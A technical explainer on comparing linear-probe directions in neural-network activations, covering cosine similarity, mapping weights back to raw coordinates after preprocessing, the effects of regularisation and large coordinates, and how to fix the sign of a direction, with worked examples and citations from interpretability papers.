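# Comparing the directions of two linear probes: cosine similarity, sign, and what weak overlap shows

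## What a probe's direction is and why people compare two of them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries information about some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Training produces one weight for each number in the network's internal state, and these weights define a direction in the space of those states. Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, as Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) observe in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. They tend to treat a cosine near 1 as evidence that the network represents one thing, and a cosine near 0 as evidence that it represents two.

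### Activations, probes and weight vectors

Most of this work concerns language models. A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, commonly a few dozen. Each token position has a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The activations at one layer and token position are the numbers in that position's vector at that layer. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, recorded vectors of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model.

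An activation vector is a list of *d* numbers, so the vector for each input is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. This activation space contains the activation vectors at one layer and one token position. Researchers often average the vectors over several positions first (Tsatsos used the last eight tokens of each prompt), and activation space is then the space of those averages.

To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher runs a few hundred harmful and harmless requests through the model, records the activation vector *x* for each, and looks for a weight vector *w* and an offset *b* such that the score

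w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

comes out high for the harmful requests and low for the harmless ones. The points with a score of exactly zero form the boundary, which is a straight line in two dimensions, a flat plane in three and a hyperplane beyond that. The weight vector stands at right angles to the boundary and points the way the score rises fastest. Moving an activation parallel to the boundary leaves its score unchanged, so a probe registers only the component of *x* that lies along *w*. Multiplying *w* and *b* by ten changes no classification either, which is why people who compare probes discard the length of *w* and keep its direction.

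Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

### Three ways to get a direction

The simplest way to build a linear probe is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of the negative class from that of the positive class. The result, δ = μ₊ − μ₋, serves directly as the weight vector, without any optimization.

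Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and searches for the *w* and *b* that make the training labels as probable as possible. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights. Without it, the weights grow without limit when the probe can classify every training example correctly, although their direction settles. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), where the activations had far more dimensions than there were examples, logistic regression classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts.

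Fisher's linear discriminant also uses covariance, the average product of two coordinates' deviations from their own means. Covariance is positive when the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together and zero when they have no linear relation. The covariance of a coordinate with itself is its variance. The covariance matrix Σ contains the covariance of every pair of coordinates. Fisher's direction is w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is computed within the classes and δ is the difference between the class means. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks δ along directions in which members of a class vary widely and stretches it along directions in which they vary little.

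With fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated Σ has no inverse. A common remedy is to keep only the first few principal components of the activations. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reduces activations of 2,304 numbers to 200 components before the Fisher step. It uses the resulting direction only to measure accuracy, and uses the plain difference of means for everything else.

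A picture in two dimensions shows how the recipes can come apart. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, so that each request is a dot on a sheet of paper. The harmless requests form a cloud around the point (0, 0) and the harmful ones a cloud around (2, 0), two units to the right. Both coordinates have variance 1 within each class and covariance 0.8 with each other, which makes both clouds long and thin and leaning to the upper right. (The first principal component of either cloud runs up that diagonal, with variance 1.8, against 0.2 across it.)

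The difference of means points straight to the right, and its boundary is a vertical line halfway between the clouds. That line puts the upper end of the harmless cloud and the lower end of the harmful one on the wrong side. Fisher's direction is proportional to (1, −0.8), so it points right and downwards, and its boundary leans with the clouds and passes between them. If the clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), the AUROC is 0.92 for the difference of means and 0.99 for Fisher's direction. Logistic regression also approaches Fisher's direction when it has enough data of this kind. The two directions are 39° apart, although both come from the same dots, so a good weight vector need not point along the difference between the class means.

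### What the cosine measures

The plain cosine of two vectors *u* and *v* is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of 26°, 0.5 is 60°, and 0.1 is 84°, close to a right angle. Squaring the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, which is 81%, 25% and 1% for those three values. In the picture of the two clouds, the difference of means and Fisher's direction have a cosine of 0.78.

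Plain cosine similarity treats every coordinate equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary, so some researchers weight it by the data's covariance.

### What people compare, and what they hope to conclude

If probes trained for the same concept on two datasets have similar directions, the network may have a single general direction for that concept. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compares probes for machine-written text across 16 datasets. Their weight vectors are highly aligned within a benchmark and moderately aligned across benchmarks. The paper interprets this as evidence of a shared direction, which would explain why the probes work on text from other sources.

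Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, drew conclusions from both high and low cosines. They trained probes on small models that take images as well as text, using scenes from a driving simulator. The probe for the presence of a pedestrian was more similar to the probe for the presence of a traffic barrel than to probes for other concepts, and they inferred that the probes had captured presence itself to some extent. In one model, InternVL3.5, the two presence probes were much less similar, though both performed well. They speculated that this model encodes which object is in the scene more than the fact that something is there.

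Earlier work on truthfulness treated dissimilar probes as evidence that language models have no general truth direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) call this inference flawed, because a general direction may exist that neither probe has found. A single probe they trained on all their datasets together performed well on each.

When researchers compare probes for two concepts on one dataset, they usually hope for a low cosine, as evidence that the network represents the concepts separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compares a direction for sycophantic agreement, where a model agrees with a user who is wrong, with one for genuine agreement. The cosine is about 0.99 in the early layers and falls below 0.2 in the middle ones, and the paper concludes that the model encodes the two behaviours independently.

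*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports a cosine of around 0.1 in Llama 2 between a direction for harmful content and a direction for refusing a request. It concludes from this and from experiments that the two directions produce refusals in different ways. Pushing activations along either direction could make a model refuse harmless instructions, though in Llama 2 the harmfulness direction did so much less often. In a further experiment, the two directions had opposite effects on the same task.

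Researchers also train the same probe twice, on different samples of the same data, and hope for a high cosine as evidence that the probe has found something in the network and not an accident of the sample. The results vary widely. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained each of 150 logistic-regression probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The least similar pair among the five had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means on the same data. This was a fairly easy test, because any two of the five versions shared three quarters of their training questions. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes for toxic text on separate samples from one source and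 found a mean cosine of 0.25. They interpreted the probes as ten different decision boundaries.

Directions from two layers of one network can be compared because every layer adds to the same residual stream, as *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) argues. A concept's direction often changes from layer to layer, though people who make this comparison are looking for one that stays stable. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares a concept's direction at the start and end of the stretch of layers in which it forms, and finds a mean cosine of 0.285 over 493 pairs of concept and model.

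How stable a probe's direction appears also depends on which layers are compared. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes from layers 29 to 59 have cosines of at least 0.5 with one another but are nearly orthogonal to probes from layers 2 to 17. The paper still describes one axis that stays stable across most of the network. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) treats drift with depth as normal. To compare two concepts, it computes the cosine between their directions within each layer and then averages over layers, because the two directions change together.

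The remaining comparison is between a model and its fine-tuned successor, which is the same network after further training, for instance into a chat assistant. A high cosine should mean that the representation survived and an old probe is still usable. For probes of evaluation awareness (signs inside a model that it is processing a test), *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of at least 0.998 among three successors of one base model, at both model sizes it covers. Against the base model, the cosines are 0.72 and 0.83. The paper uses these two numbers both to conclude that the direction already existed in the base model and that further training stabilised it, and to call the base direction "markedly distinct".

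Tsatsos measured the angle between the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts in a base model and the corresponding direction in its successor. The angles ranged from 17° to 35°, or cosines of 0.96 to 0.82. The base models' probes still performed about as well on the successors, with AUROC changes between −0.011 and +0.027, and the size of the angle did not predict the size of the change.

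### Where a small cosine can come from

All of these conclusions are about the network, but the cosine only compares two fitted vectors. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares the difference of means with the weights of a trained probe at each of a model's 28 layers. Both directions separate the classes almost perfectly, with AUROC above 0.99. Their cosine averages 0.85 and drops to a little over 0.75 in the middle layers.

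*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with five fitting methods and states that values well below 1 "mean genuinely different directions". This is geometrically correct, but all five methods used the same model, layer and behaviour. A difference between two of the directions therefore reflects how the methods fit them and is not evidence that the model represents the behaviour in several ways.

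A small cosine can come from the network, the data, or the way the researchers fitted the probes. The network may represent the two properties along separate directions. The datasets may differ in something that correlates with the label, such as the length or topic of the texts, and each probe may have picked up its own dataset's version of it. Or the probes may differ because of the fitting method, the weight penalty, the scaling of the coordinates, or noise from a small sample.

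The cosine alone does not show whether two probes have found the same property. Directions for two separate behaviours had a cosine below 0.2 in the sycophancy work, but ten probes for a single property in a single model had an average cosine of 0.25. The sycophancy result is easier to believe because its directions are differences of means, which varied far less from sample to sample than logistic-regression weights did in Mehrafarin and Konstas's data.

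## Putting both weight vectors into the same coordinates

Mismatched coordinates are the easiest cause of a small cosine to remove. Researchers usually transform activations before training a probe, by subtracting means, dividing by standard deviations or keeping only a few principal components. The software then returns a weight vector for the transformed activations. Before taking a cosine, researchers have to convert both vectors to the same coordinate system, usually raw coordinates, which are the network's activation coordinates before any scaling or dimension reduction.

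### Every score has to stay the same

The common kinds of preprocessing multiply the activation *x* by a fixed matrix A and add a fixed vector *t*, so that the probe receives z = Ax + t. If training on *z* produced the weights *u* and the offset *c*, the score is

u·z + c = u·(Ax + t) + c = (Aᵀu)·x + (u·t + c),

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The right-hand side is a probe on raw activations, with weight vector w = Aᵀu and offset b = u·t + c. It gives every input the same score as the original probe, and no other raw weight vector does so for every possible *x*. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the same rule in the opposite direction, for a probe that has to follow its activations into new coordinates.

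In the formulas below, *m* is the mean that the preprocessing subtracted, σ is the list of the coordinates' standard deviations, and division by σ is coordinate by coordinate. The columns of V are the retained principal components, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Λ is the diagonal matrix of the variances along these components. Whitening rescales each component to variance 1.

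| Preprocessing | What the probe receives | Raw weight vector |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | (x − m) / σ | u / σ |
| Projection on principal components | Vᵀ(x − m) | V u |
| Whitening | Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ(x − m) | V Λ^(−1/2) u |
| Standardisation, then projection | Vᵀ((x − m) / σ) | (V u) / σ |
| Standardisation, then whitening | Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ((x − m) / σ) | (V Λ^(−1/2) u) / σ |

The raw offset is b = c − w·m in every row. Some papers, such as *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026), whiten with Σ^(−1/2) instead. The raw weights are then Σ^(−1/2)u, which is the same vector, because the two kinds of whitening differ only by a rotation.

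For any longer chain, the rule is to undo the last step first:

```
w, b = u, c
for step in reversed(steps):
    if step scales:    w = w / s        # z = (x - m) / s
    if step projects:  w = V @ w        # z = V.T @ (x - m)
    b = b - dot(w, m)                   # m = mean this step subtracted, or 0

raw = X @ w + b
old = probe_score(preprocess(X))
assert max(abs(raw - old)) < 1e-4 * std(old)
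```

The last three lines check that raw and reduced scores agree up to rounding error. This catches the common mistakes, such as transposing V (scikit-learn stores the components as rows) or multiplying by σ instead of dividing. The identity holds for every vector, so *X* can be random numbers. These are a stricter test than real activations, which hardly vary in many directions, so errors in those directions can go unnoticed.

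A difference of means needs the opposite treatment because it is a displacement between two points. When the activations change from *x* to Ax + t, the difference changes from δ to Aδ, so multiplying the standardised difference δ/σ by σ recovers the raw difference δ. But a standardised difference used as a probe is a weight vector, and dividing it by σ gives δ/σ² in raw coordinates. Only this second vector reproduces the probe's scores. Yao, Li and Liu treat displacements and weight vectors as different kinds of object, although software stores both as a list of *d* numbers.

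### Cosine 0 before mapping back, 0.98 after

Suppose that activations have two coordinates with standard deviations 1 and 10, and that two probes trained on the standardised data have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is 0. Dividing by the standard deviations gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) in raw coordinates, and now the cosine is

(1 − 0.01) / (1 + 0.01) = 0.98,

an angle of 11°. The score check confirms the mapping. An input that lies 2 above the mean in the first coordinate and 30 above it in the second has the standardised values 2 and 3, so the probes score it 5 and −1. In raw coordinates the scores are 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 and 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.

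The two probes behave differently even though their raw cosine, computed in the network's own coordinates, is 0.98. They scored the same input 5 and −1, and over the whole dataset their scores have a correlation of exactly zero. The raw cosine is high because of the units. A coordinate with a large spread needs only a small raw weight, so the coordinate with the small spread determines the raw cosine. If the two standard deviations were exchanged, the same standardised weights would have a raw cosine of −0.98.

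The standardised cosine is no more reliable than the raw one, because it depends on the dataset used to compute the standard deviations. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) adds that standardisation depends on the original coordinates and does not remove the correlations between them. For example, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 in both raw and standardised coordinates, but if the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, the probes' scores do too.

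A more basic reason to distrust the network's own units is also that its outputs don't fully determine them. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider the last layer, where the network multiplies its internal vector by a matrix to produce its outputs. Under mild conditions, the outputs fix that vector only up to an invertible linear map. Stretching some of its coordinates and compensating in the final matrix can therefore change the cosines between probes without changing the network's behaviour. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* did this with a network that classifies small images. The more unevenly the transformation stretched the space, the more the cosines changed, while the network's function stayed the same.

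In general, only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale preserve cosines, as Yao, Li and Liu explain. How much a network's coordinates can change without changing its function depends on where one reads the network. In attention, the part of a layer that moves information between token positions, the model uses its query and key vectors only through their dot products. A matching change to the keys can therefore cancel any invertible matrix applied to the queries, so a cosine between directions at either place gives no information about the function the model computes. This freedom doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject cosines there, where most comparisons in this field are made.

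### Mapping back does not undo the penalty

Mapping back expresses a trained probe in raw activation coordinates, but training on raw activations would have produced a different probe, because the usual penalty on large weights depends on the coordinates.

Training on standardised activations gives a penalty proportional to the sum of uᵢ², which equals the sum of σᵢ²wᵢ² because uᵢ = σᵢwᵢ. Training on raw activations penalises the sum of wᵢ² instead. A raw coordinate with standard deviation 10 needs a tenth of the weight to move the score as far as one with standard deviation 1, so it incurs a hundredth of the raw penalty. Mehrafarin and Konstas standardise so that the penalty applies equally to all coordinates and a few with high variance do not dominate the probe.

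Training on standardised rather than raw data can greatly change a probe's direction, even after its weights are mapped back to raw coordinates. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the class means lie equally many standard deviations apart on both. A logistic regression with a very strong penalty points along the difference of means in the coordinates it was trained on. Trained on standardised data, it gives the direction (1, 1), which maps back to (1, 0.1) in raw coordinates. Trained on raw data, it gives (1, 10). The cosine between these two raw vectors is 0.20, even though the dataset, concept and fitting method are the same.

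Dropping the penalty does not always remove the effect of scaling. When a probe can classify every training example correctly, unpenalised logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. A margin is a distance, so it also depends on the scaling. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* shows that the widest-margin probe on whitened data has the smallest average squared score on the training examples, whereas the one on raw data has the shortest weight vector.

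Fitting Fisher's direction in transformed coordinates and mapping it back gives exactly the same direction as fitting it in the original coordinates, provided the covariance matrix is invertible and unregularised. For other probes, the best precaution is to fit both with the same scaling and penalty strength before comparing them.

### Principal components, shared and separate

When two probes use the same principal components and no rescaling, mapping back leaves their cosine unchanged. The dot product of the raw vectors is

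(V u_A)·(V u_B) = u_A·(VᵀV u_B) = u_A·u_B,

because VᵀV is the identity matrix when the columns of V are orthonormal. The lengths stay the same too. A cosine computed from 64 reduced numbers is then the cosine in the full space, although unrelated vectors have larger cosines by chance in 64 dimensions than in 4,096.

Any rescaling breaks the equality. If the researcher standardised before projecting, the reduced cosine equals the cosine in standardised coordinates, not the raw one. Whitening can make the reduced and raw cosines differ greatly. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* reports variances from about 0.015 to 36.6 along the components. If two whitened weights of equal size at the ends of that range are converted back to unwhitened coordinates, the weight on the component along which the activations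 hardly vary becomes about 49 times the other.

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones on two datasets, one from Twitter and one from Reddit. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components separately for each dataset, model and input format. Probes trained on the same dataset in the same format shared their components, so their reduced weights could be compared directly. To compare probes across the two datasets, the researchers first mapped the directions back to the full space. Without that step the cosine would have been meaningless, because the third reduced coordinate is one direction for the Twitter data and another for the Reddit data, and the sign of each principal component is arbitrary.

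Separate components also limit how large the cosine can be after mapping back. It cannot exceed the largest singular value of V_AᵀV_B, the most that this matrix can stretch a vector. This is also the cosine of the smallest angle between any direction in one set of components and any direction in the other. If two sets of 64 components in a space of 4,096 had nothing to do with each other, the cap would be about 0.25, and a cosine of 0.2 would be close to the maximum. Datasets from one network usually have some dominant directions in common, which raises the cap, but it takes one line of code to compute and is worth reporting beside the cosine. (If the researcher standardised first, the columns of V divided by σ take the place of V, after one has made them orthonormal again.)

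A tighter limit applies to a particular probe A. The highest cosine that any probe restricted to B's components can have with A's raw weight vector w_A is ‖V_Bᵀw_A‖ / ‖w_A‖, the length of w_A's projection onto those components divided by the length of w_A.

Every back-mapped vector V u has zero weight in directions orthogonal to the retained components. If the projection keeps 64 components out of 4,096, those directions span 4,032 dimensions. The weights there are zero because the projection discarded those dimensions before training, so they are not evidence that the network has nothing relevant there. A concept can be readable from directions along which the activations vary little. To check, a researcher can train a second probe on what the projection removed, x − VVᵀx.

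### Probes with several rows, and normalised activations

A probe for more than two classes has a matrix of weights with one row per class. The softmax version turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities don't determine the direction of any single row, because adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding a long enough vector to all the rows of two unrelated probes would bring the cosines between their rows close to 1 without changing any prediction. The difference between two rows stays the same when a vector is added to both. The vector w₂ − w₁ is the direction along which the odds of class 2 against class 1 rise fastest, and for a probe with only two classes it is the logistic-regression weight vector.

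Theodoridis and colleagues used such a difference for probes that count objects in a driving scene. Each probe has five rows, for zero to four objects, and they subtracted the row for one object from the row for two to get the direction from one object to two. The direction from three to four may differ, so the cosine between two such vectors compares one step of counting, not the concept of number as a whole. To single out one class of a softmax probe, one can subtract the mean of all the rows from that class's row. Probes trained one class against the rest need neither subtraction, since each row is a separate binary probe.

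The difference of rows still has to be converted back to raw coordinates. Theodoridis and colleagues standardised the activations separately for each dataset, so the pedestrian probe and the traffic-barrel probe each have their own means and standard deviations. They divided the weights by σ for their experiments in changing the model's output, but they describe the cosines only as similarity between learned weights and don't mention dividing by σ there. If they compared the standardised weights, each vector was in its own units, which may account for some of the variation in cosine between pairs of concepts.

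Some researchers divide each activation vector by its own length before training. No fixed matrix can reverse this, because the factor 1/‖x‖ differs from input to input. The probe's score is u·x/‖x‖ + c, so *x* and 2*x* get the same score. A linear probe on raw activations, with weight vector *w*, gives them the same score only when w·x = 0. In raw activation space, the normalised probe's boundary is a plane through the origin if *c* is zero and a curved surface otherwise. We can still compare two probes trained on length-normalised activations in the normalised coordinates, if we first undo any preprocessing applied after the normalisation.

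The normalisation that networks apply internally raises the same difficulty and is easy to miss. In the software Tsatsos used to extract activations, the last layer's output has already passed through the model's final normalisation, but the outputs of earlier layers have not. He found that this affected one of his many comparisons. Theodoridis and colleagues computed their cosines only between probes taken from after the final normalisation, so the probes were at least treated alike.

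### Very large coordinates and the choice of scale

The residual stream of a language model typically has a few coordinates with very large values, which can almost entirely determine the raw cosine between two difference-of-means vectors. Suppose two such vectors with 4,096 coordinates both have the value 200 at one coordinate, and their other coordinates are unrelated numbers of about size 1. Their cosine is then about 200² / (200² + 4,095) = 0.91. If the large coordinate has opposite signs in the two vectors, the cosine is about −0.91.

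Weight vectors have the opposite problem, because mapping them back divides by σ, which enlarges the weights on coordinates that hardly vary. Ying and colleagues note that fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions in their activations effectively carry the variance. The thousands of others can add noise to a plain cosine and hide a real alignment between two probes.

Tsatsos measured how much the choice of scale matters when comparing base models with successors distilled from them, that is, trained further on a stronger model's output. He computed the cosine between the two models' difference-of-means vectors in three ways: with both models' activations divided by the base model's standard deviations, with each model's activations divided by its own, and with no scaling. He did this eight times per model family, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. The table gives the mean cosines,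 with the range over the eight runs for the unscaled ones.

| Base model | Difference of means, common scale | Difference of means, own scales | Difference of means, raw | Probe weights, raw | Probe weights, own scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.820 | 0.825 | 0.875 (0.63 to 0.99) | 0.671 | 0.714 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.911 (0.84 to 0.99) | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.912 (0.75 to 1.00) | 0.754 | 0.774 |
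| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.868 | 0.976 (0.92 to 1.00) | 0.772 | 0.800 |

The raw cosines for the mathematics model range from 0.63 to 0.99 across the eight versions, although the two models and the concept stayed the same. A researcher who ran only one version could have reported either moderate overlap or near identity. Tsatsos attributes the instability to the few very large coordinates and does not interpret the raw values. One of the eight runs for this model also used the normalised last layer, but the range is wide for Qwen2.5-14B too, where no run did. Cosines computed with a common scale and with separate scales differ by at most 0.013 at the layers he chose and by at most 0.025 at any layer.

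The cosines between probe weights differ by 0.01 to 0.04 between raw coordinates and separate scales, so in this case a researcher who forgot to map the weights back would have reached much the same conclusion. This may not hold for probes from two different datasets, because the two models in each pair here processed the same prompts and had similar spreads in each coordinate. Tsatsos also calls the weight cosines lower bounds on agreement, since he did not measure how much two probes trained on the same model would differ.

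The common scale applies one fixed transformation to both vectors, but someone has to choose it. Reporting the cosine both in raw coordinates and on one stated common scale takes little extra work. If the two values lead to different conclusions, the cosine comparison is inconclusive.

### When there is no common space

This comparison assumes that both probes read the same activation space. Two models trained independently don't share coordinates, even if both have vectors of 4,096 numbers, because each starts from its own random weights and nothing ties coordinate 17 of one to coordinate 17 of the other. The cosine between their probes will be near 0 however similar the models are. If the vectors have different widths, such as 3,584 and 5,120, the dot product is undefined. A base model and its successor are comparable only because the successor's training starts from the base model's weights.

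Comparing weight vectors from unrelated models requires a map between their activation spaces. A researcher can run the same inputs through both models, fit a matrix M that predicts model B's activations from model A's, and convert B's weight vector to A's coordinates as Mᵀw_B. The same rule applies to preprocessing, but here M is only an approximation, so a low cosine may reflect a poor fit. Comparing the two probes' scores on the same inputs requires no map.

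The problem is less obvious when two probes read different positions in one network. The activation vectors have equal length and come from the same network weights, so a cosine between the probes can be computed, but each position has its own activation space with its own means and variances. Theodoridis and colleagues trained each probe on 4,096 numbers, half of them an average over the image's tokens and half from the last token. They compared only the last-token halves of the weight vectors, which keeps the positions matched. Even so, the last-token half of a jointly trained weight vector is not the probe that training on the last token alone would produce, because the two halves are fitted together to separate the classes.

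Layers all add to the same residual stream, which gives some reason to treat their directions as sharing coordinates. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* took four difference-of-means directions from layers between 12 and 41 of one model, and three of them had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. Values that high are hard to explain if the coordinates change completely with depth, although a few very large coordinates could contribute to them. Yao, Li and Liu are stricter and ask for an explicit map between any two places where the network is read. Their caution matters most when the cosine is low, because the concept's direction or the meaning of the coordinates may have changed between the two layers.

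## Deciding what the sign of a direction means

Even when two weight vectors are in the same coordinates, the sign of their cosine needs interpretation. A cosine of −0.6 can mean that the two probes classify inputs in opposite ways. It can also mean that one researcher coded lies as 1 and another coded them as 0, or that an algorithm returned one of two equally good answers that differ only in sign. The vectors alone do not distinguish these cases, so a researcher has to know what determined each vector's sign.

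### Labels give a probe its sign

A supervised probe gets its sign from its labels, so if two probes treat the same class as positive, a negative cosine between them is a real result. Ignoring the offset, *w* and −*w* share a decision boundary but assign opposite classes, because an input that scores 3 on one scores −3 on the other. Negating *w* also reverses the ranking of examples, apart from ties, so the AUROC of −*w* is 1 minus that of *w*. For example, 0.95 becomes 0.05.

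Swapping the labels negates the probe exactly. The difference of means becomes μ₋ − μ₊ = −δ, and Fisher's direction becomes −Σ⁻¹δ. In logistic regression, negating *w* and *b* turns every probability *p* into 1 − *p*, as the swapped labels require, and doesn't change the usual penalty, which contains only squared weights.

A probe's sign can easily be flipped by accident. The scikit-learn library sorts class names alphabetically and treats the last one as positive, so a high score means honesty if the classes are named "deceptive" and "honest", but lying if they are named "honest" and "lying". Two probes trained on the same data under these two pairs of names would have a cosine of −1. Testing each probe on held-out examples from its own dataset, with one written definition of the positive class, catches the mistake. A probe with an AUROC near 0.05 on its own data almost certainly has swapped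 labels, and multiplying its direction by −1 corrects the error.

### Directions whose sign is arbitrary

Principal components have no labels to fix their sign. The variance along a component *v* is vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix, and −*v* gives the same value. The singular value decomposition, which most software uses to compute the components, has the same ambiguity. It writes the data matrix as a sum of terms s·u·vᵀ, where *s* is positive and *u* and *v* have length 1, and negating both *u* and *v* leaves their product unchanged. *σ-PCA* (2023) notes that the decomposition is unique up to these signs only if the values of *s* all differ. If several are equal, any rotation of their vectors is equally valid. Some software adds a convention, such as making the largest entry positive, which makes the output reproducible but doesn't connect the sign to any concept.

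Contrast-consistent search has a similar ambiguity built into its loss. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced it to find a truth direction without labels. They complete each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the mean of each group so that the probe cannot simply separate texts ending in "Yes" from texts ending in "No". A linear probe then gives each completion a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises the average of

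(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0, which rules out the uninformative answer of 0.5 for both. Neither term uses the correct answer, and exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ leaves both terms unchanged. For the cat question, a probe that gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1 has the same loss, 0.01, as a probe that gives "Yes" 0.1 and "No" 0.9.

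Negating the weights and the offset produces this exchange. Each probability *p* becomes 1 − *p*, so the first term becomes (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)², which is the same number. The second becomes min(1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which is the same if p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1. Otherwise the original loss exceeds the negated one by

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)(1 − |p⁺ − p⁻|).

For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the two probes' losses are 0.05 and 0.02. The difference is small, and which probe has the lower loss depends on whether the probabilities add up to more or less than 1, not on which answer is true. Burns and colleagues start each run from random weights and keep the best of ten, so chance largely decides which of the two probes they get. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes the more general point that the predictor learns the contrast between activations, not the absolute classes.

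The ambiguity in a probe's sign can change what one concludes about a model. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, apply contrast-consistent search to pairs of harmful and safe statements. They call a model "safe-aligned" if its probe gives high probability to the safe statements and "harm-aligned" if it gives high probability to the harmful ones. Negating the probe swaps the two labels. Their main consistency measure cannot distinguish the two cases either, because it multiplies the signs of two differences, and negating the probe flips both signs. A harm-aligned result is therefore evidence about the model only if something outside the loss, such as a set of labelled factual statements, has fixed the probe's sign.

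### Three ways to fix an arbitrary sign

The best way to choose the sign is to score a small set of labelled examples with the direction, then multiply the direction by −1 if the positives score lower on average than the negatives. This works whenever the concept has a positive side that people can label. The number of examples needed depends on how well the direction separates the classes. If scores are Gaussian with equal spread in both classes, ten examples per class give the wrong sign about 2 times in 100,000 for a direction with an AUROC of 0.9, but 21% of the time for one with an AUROC of 0.6. With 100 examples per class, the error rate for an AUROC of 0.6 falls to 0.6%.

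The labelled examples used to choose the sign should come from the dataset on which the direction was fitted, not the test dataset. If a direction found on trivia questions gives reversed scores on political claims, choosing its sign on the political claims would hide the reversal and make the direction appear to work. For the same reason, nobody should reorient a supervised probe whose labels are already correct.

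Burns and colleagues describe a way to fix the sign without labels, in principle. If the probe puts statements A and B on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true. The side where the probe puts "A and B" is therefore the false side. This works only if the model represents the truth of combined statements as well as simple ones.

Without labels, a researcher can orient a group of directions against a common reference vector *r* by negating every direction whose dot product with *r* is negative. This suits repeated estimates of one direction, such as the first principal component from many random subsamples. *VDW-GNNs* (2025) uses a related rule for singular vectors at different points of a graph, requiring non-negative inner products between them, and notes that each individual vector's sign is still ambiguous. Such a rule makes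 the signs agree with one another but does not show which end means "true". *A particle-based variational approach to Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2018) also needs a consistent sign convention, because it learns transformations of some datasets' singular vectors and applies them to new datasets.

A reference vector *r* works badly for setting signs if the directions are nearly at right angles to it. For example, two directions in a plane with *r*, 80° to either side of it, both have a cosine of 0.17 with *r*, so the procedure leaves their signs unchanged. But the angle between them is 160°, so their cosine is −0.94, and negating one of them would make it 0.94. After this step, the signs of the cosines with *r* are also uninformative, because the procedure has made them all non-negative.

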